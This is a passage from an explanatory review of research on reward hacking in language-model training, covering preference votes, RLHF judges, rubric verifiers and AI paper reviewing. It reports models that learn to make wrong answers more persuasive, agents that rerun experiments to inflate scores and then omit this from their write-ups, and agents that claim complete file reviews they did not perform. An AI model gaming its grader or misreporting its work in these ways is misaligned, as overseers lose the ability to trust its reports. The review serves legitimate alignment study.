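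All the agents received votes, so the experiment can't show how much they would have gained from three more days of training without votes. With ten chatbots, a correlation of −0.19 is also compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction.

Arena has started to use evidence other than votes. Since June 2026 it has ranked AI agents partly on what users do, such as downloading a file or asking the agent to try again. These signals are harder to influence with bold text, but they can also reward the wrong behavior. One of the scores originally measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so an agent that made no mistakes got no credit, and one that made many had more chances to earn it. In September Arena changed the score to count every turn it could judge, so getting something right the first time also helps.

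Public votes are only moderate evidence that people favour length and formatting for their own sake, because the regressions can't hold content fixed. The finding on citations is more worrying because it separates the presence of citations from the support they are meant to provide. Maverick and the vote-trained chatbots are weaker evidence that optimising for votes makes such markers more common, and the flat benchmark results are only a hint that content may not improve to match.

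## Approval without correctness: training on judges who cannot check the answer

A voter who asks for instructions can usually tell whether they were easy to follow, but a judge may not have time to check whether an answer about a long document is right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what models learn from such judges. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of preference training that uses a reward model. They used tasks with known answers to compare models before and after training, making this the most direct early test of all three claims.

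In the first task, the model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. For each question, three to five people had worked out the right answer without a time limit. The model had to choose between that answer and the most tempting wrong one, then write an argument for its choice. In the second task, the model wrote Python programs to solve difficult puzzles. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its puzzle, which had 34 on average.

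For the passage questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other learned from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of the supplied tests. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's verdicts.

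After training, 35 freelancers judged the answers about passages and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. The freelancers could read the passage but had only three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on inputs of their choice. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had produced an answer.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
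|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. Wen and colleagues found that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model, from about 52%. Together with the first two columns, this implies that people approved right answers only two or three points more often than before, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers. After training with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators' judgments were less accurate than random guessing.

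The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison holds correctness constant. The evaluators also didn't put less effort into checking the trained model. They spent the full three minutes on passages in both cases, and slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds compared with 540).

When the researchers rewarded correctness itself in a further experiment, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people much less than after the original training. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, and that reinforcement learning alone doesn't make mistakes more persuasive.

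### More convincing mistakes

The original model already invented evidence for its answers about passages, but its quotations were sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other within the same argument. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and their logical gaps were harder to spot. In one example, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

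Consistency and supporting quotations are usually good signs in an argument, so they are markers in the sense used here, though less superficial ones than bullet points. It is sensible to reject an argument that contradicts itself, but the trained model's wrong answers contradicted themselves less often.

The wrong programs changed in a similar way. They had fewer helper functions (small, named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated logic, so evaluators found them harder to read and had to rely on running tests. In one case, the original model's program passed 58% of the supplied tests, but its clear structure let the evaluator find a missing condition. The trained model's program passed only 33%. The evaluator struggled to follow it, wrote three tests, and accepted it when it passed all three.

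The evaluator could find a mistake by reading the code or by writing simple tests. Unreadable code mattered because it ruled out the first, even though nobody rewarded unreadability itself. The tests closely resembled those the model had been rewarded for passing in training.

### What the models and the judges could read

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the published code for the passage experiment and found that the reward models never received the passage. The models scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument. An appendix to the original paper omits the passage from its list of the task-specific reward model's inputs, but a reader could easily miss this. Without the passage, a reward model can't tell a real quotation from an invented one, so it can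 reward little except how plausible an argument sounds.

The policy was similarly limited, because the training code cut each passage to roughly its first 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. If the model answered the remaining 13% or so perfectly and guessed on the rest, it would be right about 56% of the time. It started at about 52%, so its accuracy had almost no room to improve, whatever the reward.

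When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had published already chose B 88.5% of the time. Training had apparently produced models that picked a letter almost regardless of the question and then argued for it.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the experiment that used the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model write its reasoning before its answer. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on access to the full passage.

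In the repaired version, content improved substantially with a reward model trained on ordinary human preferences. This is strong evidence that the original experiment does not represent preference training in general. But the repaired model was still wrong on 28% of questions, and because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, its arguments for those answers may have been just as persuasive as before. They also repaired only one of the three set-ups, partly because each run took about three days on eight expensive processors.

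Wen and colleagues replied that the omission of the passage was deliberate. They argued that human raters with limited time can't check a long article either, and that the judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole text. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

The reply is a reasonable defence of withholding the passage from the reward model, since companies do collect judgements from people who haven't read the source. It doesn't explain why the policy should also lack the passage. Hurried raters are a normal part of preference training, but a developer who wanted correct answers about a document would let the policy read it.

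### Were three minutes enough?

The human evaluators had the passage, but 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,800 words, which takes an ordinary reader about a quarter of an hour. They had three minutes, enough to look up a quotation or skim for a name but not to read the whole text. Even before training, more than 40% of their verdicts were wrong.

Wen and colleagues defend the three-minute limit by pointing to earlier studies that used it and to public voting sites, where people may spend only a minute on a comparison. The limit is therefore realistic for casual votes, but less realistic for a company that pays specialists to check answers. The researchers didn't vary the limit, so nobody knows how much of the effect would remain if evaluators had half an hour. Untimed readers supplied the right answers, which shows that people could answer these questions with enough time.

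The programming result is harder to dismiss. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions, and it limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But most of the puzzles were intact, and the students could run the programs for up to ten minutes. They still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs after the model was trained, up from 30% before.

The flat correctness is less surprising given that a program could earn the full reward by passing two easy tests and failing the other 32. The reward was also a fixed rule that imitated human checking and used no one's actual preferences, so this set-up shows what can happen when training copies people's shortcuts.

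Despite the criticism, the evidence largely supports the finding that training against a judge that couldn't check the answers produced mistakes that also fooled people who could partly check them. But the criticism removes most of the support for the idea that correctness would have stayed flat under better conditions.

### Confidence and agreement

The trained arguments differed from the originals in many ways at once, so the experiment can't show which features won people over. Hosking and colleagues looked at tone more directly. They used hidden instructions to vary how technical answers were and whether they sounded authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones. When the researchers checked a sample themselves, the cautious answers contained fewer, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims that could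 be wrong.

Across all the answers, ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, although different people gave the two ratings. The researchers are cautious about the direction of this link, since a good answer may also seem more assertive. A separate check suggests that overall impressions influence how people judge facts. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question. The crowdworkers rated these answers as less factual, even though the mismatch didn't make the facts any less true and the instructions asked people to judge facts regardless of the request.

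Complex language barely changed crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors. At least in this experiment, raters trusted a confident tone more than technical vocabulary.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a mistaken belief to one that corrected it. Wen and colleagues point out that the model in those human studies had explicit instructions to deceive its readers, so the result shows that people can fall for skilful agreement, but not how often an ordinary model would produce it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia found that some reward models also score such answers higher on a sizeable minority of questions. In August 2026, Anthropic still counted sycophancy among common alignment failures.

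### Reports of work that nobody watched

Models now carry out long projects and then write reports on them, which creates a new version of the three-minute problem. A judge can read the report in a few minutes, but the work behind it may fill thousands of lines of logs.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training method. The researchers compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's achieved no real improvement.

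The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. Their transcripts show that they recognized this could inflate the results, and Fable described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable's report mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measurements, while Sol's left them out.

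Both reports also described their methods in detail, even though the mechanisms did little, and they barely mentioned the existing work that the methods drew on. Owen and Bye note that these descriptions weren't directly untrue. Readers normally take a detailed account of a mechanism as a sign that it matters, and without the experimental records they would have had little reason to doubt that. The researchers had to check every result themselves, which removed much of the benefit of having a model do the research.

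A later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly reconstructing the human method, which was probably in its training data. Its write-up didn't mention that method either.

Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured a simpler kind of overstatement on a larger scale. Twelve models had to review sets of files, and the records showed which files each model had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the model didn't read every file it was supposed to. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% ended with a report that claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. About 55% of all runs therefore ended with a misleading report.

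This test checks whether a model opened each file, so it doesn't require guessing what the model intended. Models that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults at about 1.8 times the rate of models that had read everything. Harder assignments could explain some of that difference, since they might lead to both skipped files and missed faults.

Neither study isolates preference training as the cause, because the models had been through many kinds of training and neither study compared the same model with and without the preference stage. Epoch's agents also had a score to beat, which gave them a reason to rerun experiments regardless of what their earlier training had rewarded. Human researchers oversell their work too, so a model could have learned the habit from published papers. Owen and Bye think the reruns were probably reward hacking, but leave open whether the agents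 were cheating deliberately, confused or behaving incoherently.

There is fairly strong evidence that people favour confident, coherent answers even when those answers are wrong. Wen and colleagues also provide direct evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing, though only in two small models and with rewards that ignored most of what made an answer correct. Their evidence that the content of answers improves less than their persuasiveness is much weaker, because accuracy on questions about the passages rose by 23 points when both the model and its judge could read them.

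## Rubrics: answers that meet the criteria and are worse overall

When a judge gives a long answer one overall verdict, nobody can see whether the verdict depended on the answer's facts or its confident tone. A rubric replaces that verdict with a list of criteria, and a *verifier*, usually another language model, decides during training whether the answer meets each one. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on medical and science questions, as an alternative to using reward models trained on preferences, which tend to pick up on superficial features such as length and formatting. People can also read a rubric to see why an answer scored well, and change the rubric's criteria if they want to reward something else. Shan and Shao (2026) stress this advantage in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

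The reward is the share of the total weight that an answer earns:

R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each w is the weight of a criterion. Each g is 1 if the verifier decides that the answer meets the criterion, and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented rubric for the feedback on the cycle lane paragraph:

| Criterion | Weight | Bulleted reply | Roadworks reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that roadworks closed the street for half of the second year | 5 | No | Yes |
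| Mentions confounding variables | 3 | Yes | No |
| Sets out the feedback as a list | 2 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two replies tie, although only one would help the student. Anyone who reads the rubric can see why and correct the weights. Raising the first weight to 10 would give the roadworks reply 0.67 and the bulleted reply 0.33. With a reward model, a developer would have to work out the cause from many scores.

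The tie also shows that an answer can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones, a weakness described in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). A policy whose answers seldom mention the roadworks can quickly learn to mention confounding variables every time. Grouping criteria can limit this if an answer earns credit only by meeting every criterion in the group.

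### Where rubrics help

Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. When the reward was just a model judge's mark from 1 to 10, the trained model scored 23.9%. Letting the judge see a reference answer raised this to 31.7%. Rubrics that a language model had written from reference answers gave 35.9%, about the same as human-written rubrics (34.8%). Rubrics written without reference answers gave 32.0%, so the criteria helped even without expert content and helped more with it.

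HealthBench itself uses rubrics, which might favour a model trained on them. But rubric training also beat training on plain 1-to-10 marks by up to 7%, in relative terms, on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science exam where headings and disclaimers don't raise the score.

These comparisons test rubrics against model judges that give marks, so they don't show that rubrics beat trained reward models. *Checklists are better than reward models for aligning language models*, a paper by Viswanathan and colleagues that Gunjal and colleagues cite, makes that stronger claim in its title.

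Rubrics work particularly well when the criteria cover nearly the whole task, as when a user asks for five to eight hikes in order of duration. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on instructions of this kind. The share of test answers that met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%.

Rubric training doesn't have to make answers longer either. In an experiment reported in *Autorubric* (2026), a small model's average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while its answers became 33% shorter. The researchers had used the same 81 test prompts to choose which version of the model to keep, so the gain in score is probably somewhat inflated, but reusing the prompts seems unlikely to explain such a large fall in length.

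### Answers written for the grader

He and colleagues also noticed an early form of display, in which their model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. The verifier sometimes gave these answers undeserved credit. In one example, a teacher asked for a few number jokes for a kindergarten class. The model wrote five and explained after each one how it met the requirements, then repeatedly revised a joke and printed the whole set again.

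The researchers trained the verifier on human verdicts and added two criteria to every rubric: the answer should be free of oddities such as long self-evaluation, and its last sentence should be complete. They report that this solved the problem, and with the new criteria the model gave the teacher just the jokes. They support this with examples but don't count how often the self-praise occurred.

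They also found that rewarding only answers that met every criterion worked better overall than partial credit (58.1% compared with 53.6%). Under the stricter reward, a model can't make up for failing a hard criterion by meeting easy ones. The stricter reward also had the advantage of matching the test, which counted only answers that met every criterion. Even so, partial credit did better on long conversations (64.4% compared with 56.4%).

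*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that models still write answers that claim to be correct or to satisfy the rubric, and that a judge can give these answers high scores. The researchers regraded them with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each criterion.

### Credit that stronger judges reject

The most detailed study of these problems is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). Three of the researchers had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*. The team used the group-comparison method GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they trained once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The strong verifier costs much more to run, which is one reason developers still use weak ones.

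Every 25 steps, three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts against the same rubrics. The researchers then looked at the criteria that the training verifier had newly credited, meaning those it accepted now but had rejected 25 steps earlier. Their *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three judges rejected:

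exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

N is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if all three judges reject it.

| Verifier | Subject | Agreement with the three judges' majority | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 82.9% | 39% → 65% |
| Weak | Science | 75.8% | 63% → 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

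The rates are high even at the start because the policy met only a minority of the criteria, so a verifier that wrongly accepts one unmet criterion in ten can make a large share of its awards in error. The rise during training is therefore more informative than the level. Some of that rise may come from real improvements running out, which would leave errors as a larger share of new awards. But the weak verifier's scores also kept rising after the three judges' scores had levelled off, so the policy was earning credit that better graders would not give. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise.

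Results on HealthBench, which the researchers used as an outside check, are consistent with this. With the weak verifier, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. It reached 31.6% with the strong verifier. Both models finished well above where they started, so training with even the weak verifier improved the policy.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three main groups. The examples in this table are invented:

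| What the verifier got wrong | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that wrongly earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It accepted part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | Mentions the closure and compares monthly accident rates | Mentions the closure but gives no rates |
| It treated something implied as stated | 34.6% | Says that accidents became more frequent | Says that the two totals cover different periods |
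| It accepted a related point as the exact one | 29.4% | Names the roadworks as the problem | Says that confounding variables may have affected the figures |

The last row is the closest to looking engaged without doing the task, because a vague remark on the right topic earns the credit meant for a specific finding. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions. Clearer instructions might not help much, since the verifiers were already instructed to withhold credit if an answer missed any part of a criterion.

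### Knowing when to stop

Asking three frontier models to grade every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper measure, the *self-internalisation gap*, which needs no judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and calculate how probable those answers are with and without the rubric in the prompt:

gap = average of [log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt, rubric)]

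The log-probabilities are per token. A gap of −0.5 means that the average token is about 1.6 times as probable when the policy is given the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it would write with the rubric.

In all four runs the gap closely followed the three judges' scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It also peaked within 100 steps of their scores, so a developer could use it to stop training before the answers get worse. Nothing in the weak verifier's own score showed that training should stop.

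However, the gap can only measure progress towards the rubric. With the strong verifier, it kept improving until the end of training, even though judges who didn't see the rubric came to prefer the original model.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Three judges compared answers from the original model and the medical model trained with the strong verifier. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

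The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows how much the ratings changed with training, first on the researchers' own test prompts and then on HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Change on test prompts | Change on HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
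| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Answers to the test prompts grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, so the fall in conciseness ratings is expected. The lower correctness ratings are harder to interpret because the judges were instructed to score by the number of errors, regardless of how many correct claims an answer made. An answer with no errors got a 7, and one with five or more got a 1. The judges were also instructed to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer.

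The researchers extracted individual claims from the answers. Answers that met more of the criteria that ask for content tended to contain more incorrect claims, but not a higher proportion of incorrect claims. The trained model probably made more mistakes mainly because it said more, not because it knew less medicine. A patient might still be worse off with five false statements among fifty than with two among twenty.

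No doctors or patients took part in these overall comparisons. The three judges agreed reasonably well with medical and science experts on individual criteria, but this doesn't establish that experts would share their dislike of the longer answers. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where judges without the rubric favoured the original in about 57% of the comparisons that had a clear winner both with and without the rubric.

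### Criteria that ask for more

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the rubrics reward adding things far more than they penalise faults. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for errors or forbid something carried 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble.

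Meeting a criterion that asks for something to be present isn't always display. The roadworks criterion is of this kind, and it is the most useful item in the invented rubric. About half of the weight in the real rubrics went to specific statements, such as why blood becomes more dilute during pregnancy. The trained model met 33.7% of these, up from 21.1%, which is a real gain in content according to the graders. Its gain on safety disclaimers was much larger, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer, so a model can learn to add it without learning any medicine. On criteria that check for errors or forbid something, the trained model fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

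Some criteria explicitly require markers. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric from the same collection for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in toddlers. To earn full marks, an answer must include the exact phrase "ligament laxity", use two technical names for the injury at least twice each, and have a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit". Another criterion requires a brief, direct statement of the age range. Any competent answer could give the age range in one sentence, so the extra marks depend largely on terminology and layout.

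Small rewards like these can have large effects. Suppose a disclaimer is worth 3% of a rubric's weight, so that including it raises the reward by 0.03. Mahmoud and colleagues set β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, to 0.01. By the formula from the earlier worked example, the disclaimer's reward would multiply the odds of including it by e³, or about 20. This is only a rough guide, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

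The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. As training went on, the policy met more of the criteria that require content, wrote longer answers and made more false claims, and any of these changes could have had some other cause. A test would change the balance of the rubric, train again and compare the results. The researchers didn't do this, and they trained each version only once. HealthBench's criteria include more penalties, and the results on it were milder, but that doesn't test the explanation either. The researchers only evaluated the same trained model on new prompts, and the judges who preferred the original never saw HealthBench's criteria.

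Adding penalties may not be enough. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria about common pitfalls from their rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that language models are bad at predicting which mistakes another model will make. One pitfall criterion in their published examples penalises an answer for not mentioning a treatment's risks, so it still rewards adding content.

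### Changing the rubric at every step

Yang and colleagues tried to make the rubric harder to exploit without rewriting it. Many criteria are general requests, such as good organisation, that recur across thousands of prompts. If a policy learns to open every answer with a tidy list, it earns that credit each time. Their method, *Rubric Dropout*, ignores a random selection of criteria, typically 30% or 50%, at each training step:

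R = Σ mwg / Σ mw

Here m is 1 for a criterion that counts at this step and 0 for one that doesn't. The same criteria count for all 16 answers to a prompt, since comparing them would otherwise be unfair. The verifier still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method adds almost no computation.

Suppose one answer leads its rivals because it meets a single criterion worth 5 points, and another leads because it meets five criteria worth 1 point each. If dropout gives each criterion an even chance of counting, both answers lead by 2.5 points on average. But the first leads by either 5 points or nothing, while the second usually leads by 2 or 3. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for answers that depend on one criterion. The researchers suggest, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that this slows the learning of shortcuts. The noise would also affect rewards for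 substance. If the criteria for the cycle lane feedback were part of a longer rubric, the roadworks reply would get a noisier reward than the bulleted one, because all its credit comes from one heavily weighted criterion.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to HealthBench-Hard and to ResearchQA, a set of questions about academic research. These are the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, with eight billion parameters:

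| Share of criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard: best score | HealthBench-Hard: average late in training | ResearchQA: best score | ResearchQA: average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Without dropout, the science model's late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one reached the maximum length. This is one of the clearest cases of display in these experiments, because the answers kept the structure of an analysis but had little content. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini still marked 89.5% of the criteria as met, while the stronger judge marked 46.0%. With half of the criteria dropped, the stronger judge's figure rose to 53.4%. The gains were largest on criteria requiring comparisons or limitations and smaller on those requiring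 examples, so dropout seems to have preserved some of the analysis.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Scores on ResearchQA peaked around step 200, and even with dropout the model lost at least 16 points by step 600. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would have produced a better model than continuing with dropout, if the developer could tell when to stop.

The smaller gains in medicine are also uncertain because the researchers ran most settings only once. The exception was the four-billion-parameter medical model, which they trained twice with half of the criteria dropped. Late in training, one run averaged 26.2% and the other 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. With only one of these runs, the researchers could have found a three-point improvement or none. The seven-point gain on ResearchQA is more convincing because it is larger than the difference between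 the two runs.

Near-duplicate criteria can weaken the method. If three criteria all reward headings and each has a 50% chance of being ignored, all three are ignored together only one time in eight. The researchers also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which raises this to one time in two. Dropping them this way improved the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain came from the medical model that they had trained twice, and it shrinks to about 0.9 when both runs of each method are included.

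Dropout also can't help when every answer gets full marks, because the answers then tie on any selection of criteria. After 600 steps of one training run in *OPD Before RL*, all eight answers earned full credit for 41.2% of prompts. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to rewards that can't separate excellent answers from very good ones, and concentrates on the top of the scale. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.

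Developers usually don't know which fault in the grading a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases so that they can see when a policy starts to exploit them. Another check is to delete the content that supposedly met a criterion and see whether the verifier still gives credit.

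The rubric experiments provide strong evidence that training makes rewarded features more common, especially disclaimers and length. They provide weaker evidence on whether graders favour a marker when content stays fixed, because the researchers didn't use counterfactual pairs, although some criteria explicitly require headings and set phrases. They provide moderate evidence that content doesn't improve as much as these features increase. Long training against a weak verifier produced answers with little content, but rubric-trained models also stated more of the required facts, and the judgements that their answers were worse overall came only from other models.

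## Critique: reviews that sound critical, and critics rewarded for results

A rubric works when someone can list in advance what a good answer should contain. Nobody can do this for a review of a new scientific paper, because finding the faults is the reviewer's job. A reviewer can fill the weaknesses section without finding any, since a request for more experiments or a clearer motivation would apply to most papers.

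Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, compared five models' reviews of 1,683 papers with 6,495 expert reviews of the same papers. The papers came from ICLR and NeurIPS, two large machine-learning conferences. The researchers chose papers whose reviewers largely agreed, and used the reviewers' scores to sort the papers into good, borderline and weak. The models' instructions were based on the conferences' review forms. Software then counted the scientific entities, such as methods, tasks and metrics, in each section of a review. The researchers treat each entity as a node in a graph of the review's content.

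These are the average counts for ICLR 2025:

| Section and reviewer | Good papers | Borderline papers | Weak papers | Change from good to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses, human | 9.12 | 11.20 | 13.68 | +50.0% |
| Weaknesses, GPT-4o | 3.70 | 3.87 | 3.91 | +5.7% |
| Strengths, human | 6.04 | 4.46 | 3.47 | −42.5% |
| Strengths, GPT-4o | 6.99 | 7.29 | 7.28 | +4.1% |

On good papers, GPT-4o named 59.42% fewer entities in its weaknesses sections than the human reviewers did. A short review that finds the one serious fault is better than a long list of small complaints, so this gap is less worrying than the results in the last column. A reviewer should find more to criticize in a bad paper than in a good one, but GPT-4o's criticism hardly grew for the weak papers, and it found slightly more to praise in them. Criticism that barely changes with the paper only looks engaged, as the bulleted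 reply about the cycle lane did.

A flat count doesn't prove that the criticism was generic, since GPT-4o could have picked the right four or so entities for each paper. Another measure in the study gives some reason to doubt that it did. In one group of papers, GPT-4o's weaknesses sections contained 98 entities from outside the paper for every 100 from the paper itself, compared with 69 for human reviewers. Stock complaints would produce this pattern, but so would knowledge of methods the authors overlooked.

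The comparison also favours the human reviewers, because their own scores determined which papers counted as weak. Reviewers who give a paper a low score usually write more to justify the score. A fresh group of human reviewers would have been a fairer comparison. Their count would probably have risen by less than 50%, though it seems unlikely that it would have risen by only 5.7%.

### What newer models do better

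GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the ratings that newer models give do depend on a paper's quality. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had three models review papers submitted to ICLR 2026. They took equal numbers of rejected papers, accepted papers that the conference showed as posters, and accepted papers that earned a talk. They matched the groups by topic, removed the decisions from the files and switched off web search. These are the median ratings on a scale from 0 to 10:

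| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none distinguished talks from posters. The reported test statistics fit a sample of 150 papers better than the stated 300. Assuming 150 papers, GPT-5.4 would rate a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 79% of the time, with ties split evenly. The figure would be 75% for Claude, 69% for Gemini and 92% for the human average.

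The comparison also favours the human reviewers because the conference used their ratings to make its decisions. Their average rating can take values like 5.33, while each model wrote one review and had to choose an even number. The models' failure to pick out the papers chosen for talks may therefore be weak evidence of whether they can recognise an excellent paper.

The researchers also grouped the weaknesses listed in the reviews into 14 themes. The models complained more often than people about weak comparisons with baselines, the existing methods a new one should beat. People more often complained that a paper hadn't analysed how much computing its method needed. A request for more baselines would fit most machine-learning papers, so it is a likely way to look critical without engaging with the paper. But the request is often fair, and the researchers didn't check whether each paper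 deserved the complaints they counted.

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, tested whether models find the same faults as people. They collected 50 papers from ICLR 2026 and 31 from the journal *Nature Communications*, using the versions the human reviewers had seen because authors often fix faults in later ones. GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama 4 reviewed the papers. GPT-5.5 then split every review into separate concerns and matched them with one another.

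For ICLR papers, a GPT-5 review covered 52% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers collectively raised, while a single human reviewer covered 27% of those raised by the others. Across both venues, GPT-5 found 46% of the concerns classed as essential and 12% of the minor ones. A model that produced only stock complaints probably wouldn't find essential concerns more often than minor ones.

Much of GPT-5's lead came from length. Its ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for human reviews, and contained a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11. When the researchers compared equal numbers of concerns, GPT-5 and the human reviewers covered about the same share, which is still a good result for GPT-5. But an author who receives 36 concerns has to work out which are right, and the study doesn't establish whether the concerns that no human reviewer raised were valid.

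Llama 4 and Qwen3 did worse than GPT-5. Llama 4 gave accepted papers an average of 8.00 out of 10 and rejected papers 8.03, and Qwen3's ratings were nearly as flat. Phrases like "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of Llama 4's 50 ICLR reviews, but in only 44 of 192 human ones. GPT-5 was also too generous, with an average rating of 6.8 compared with 4.3 from human reviewers, but its ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.62.

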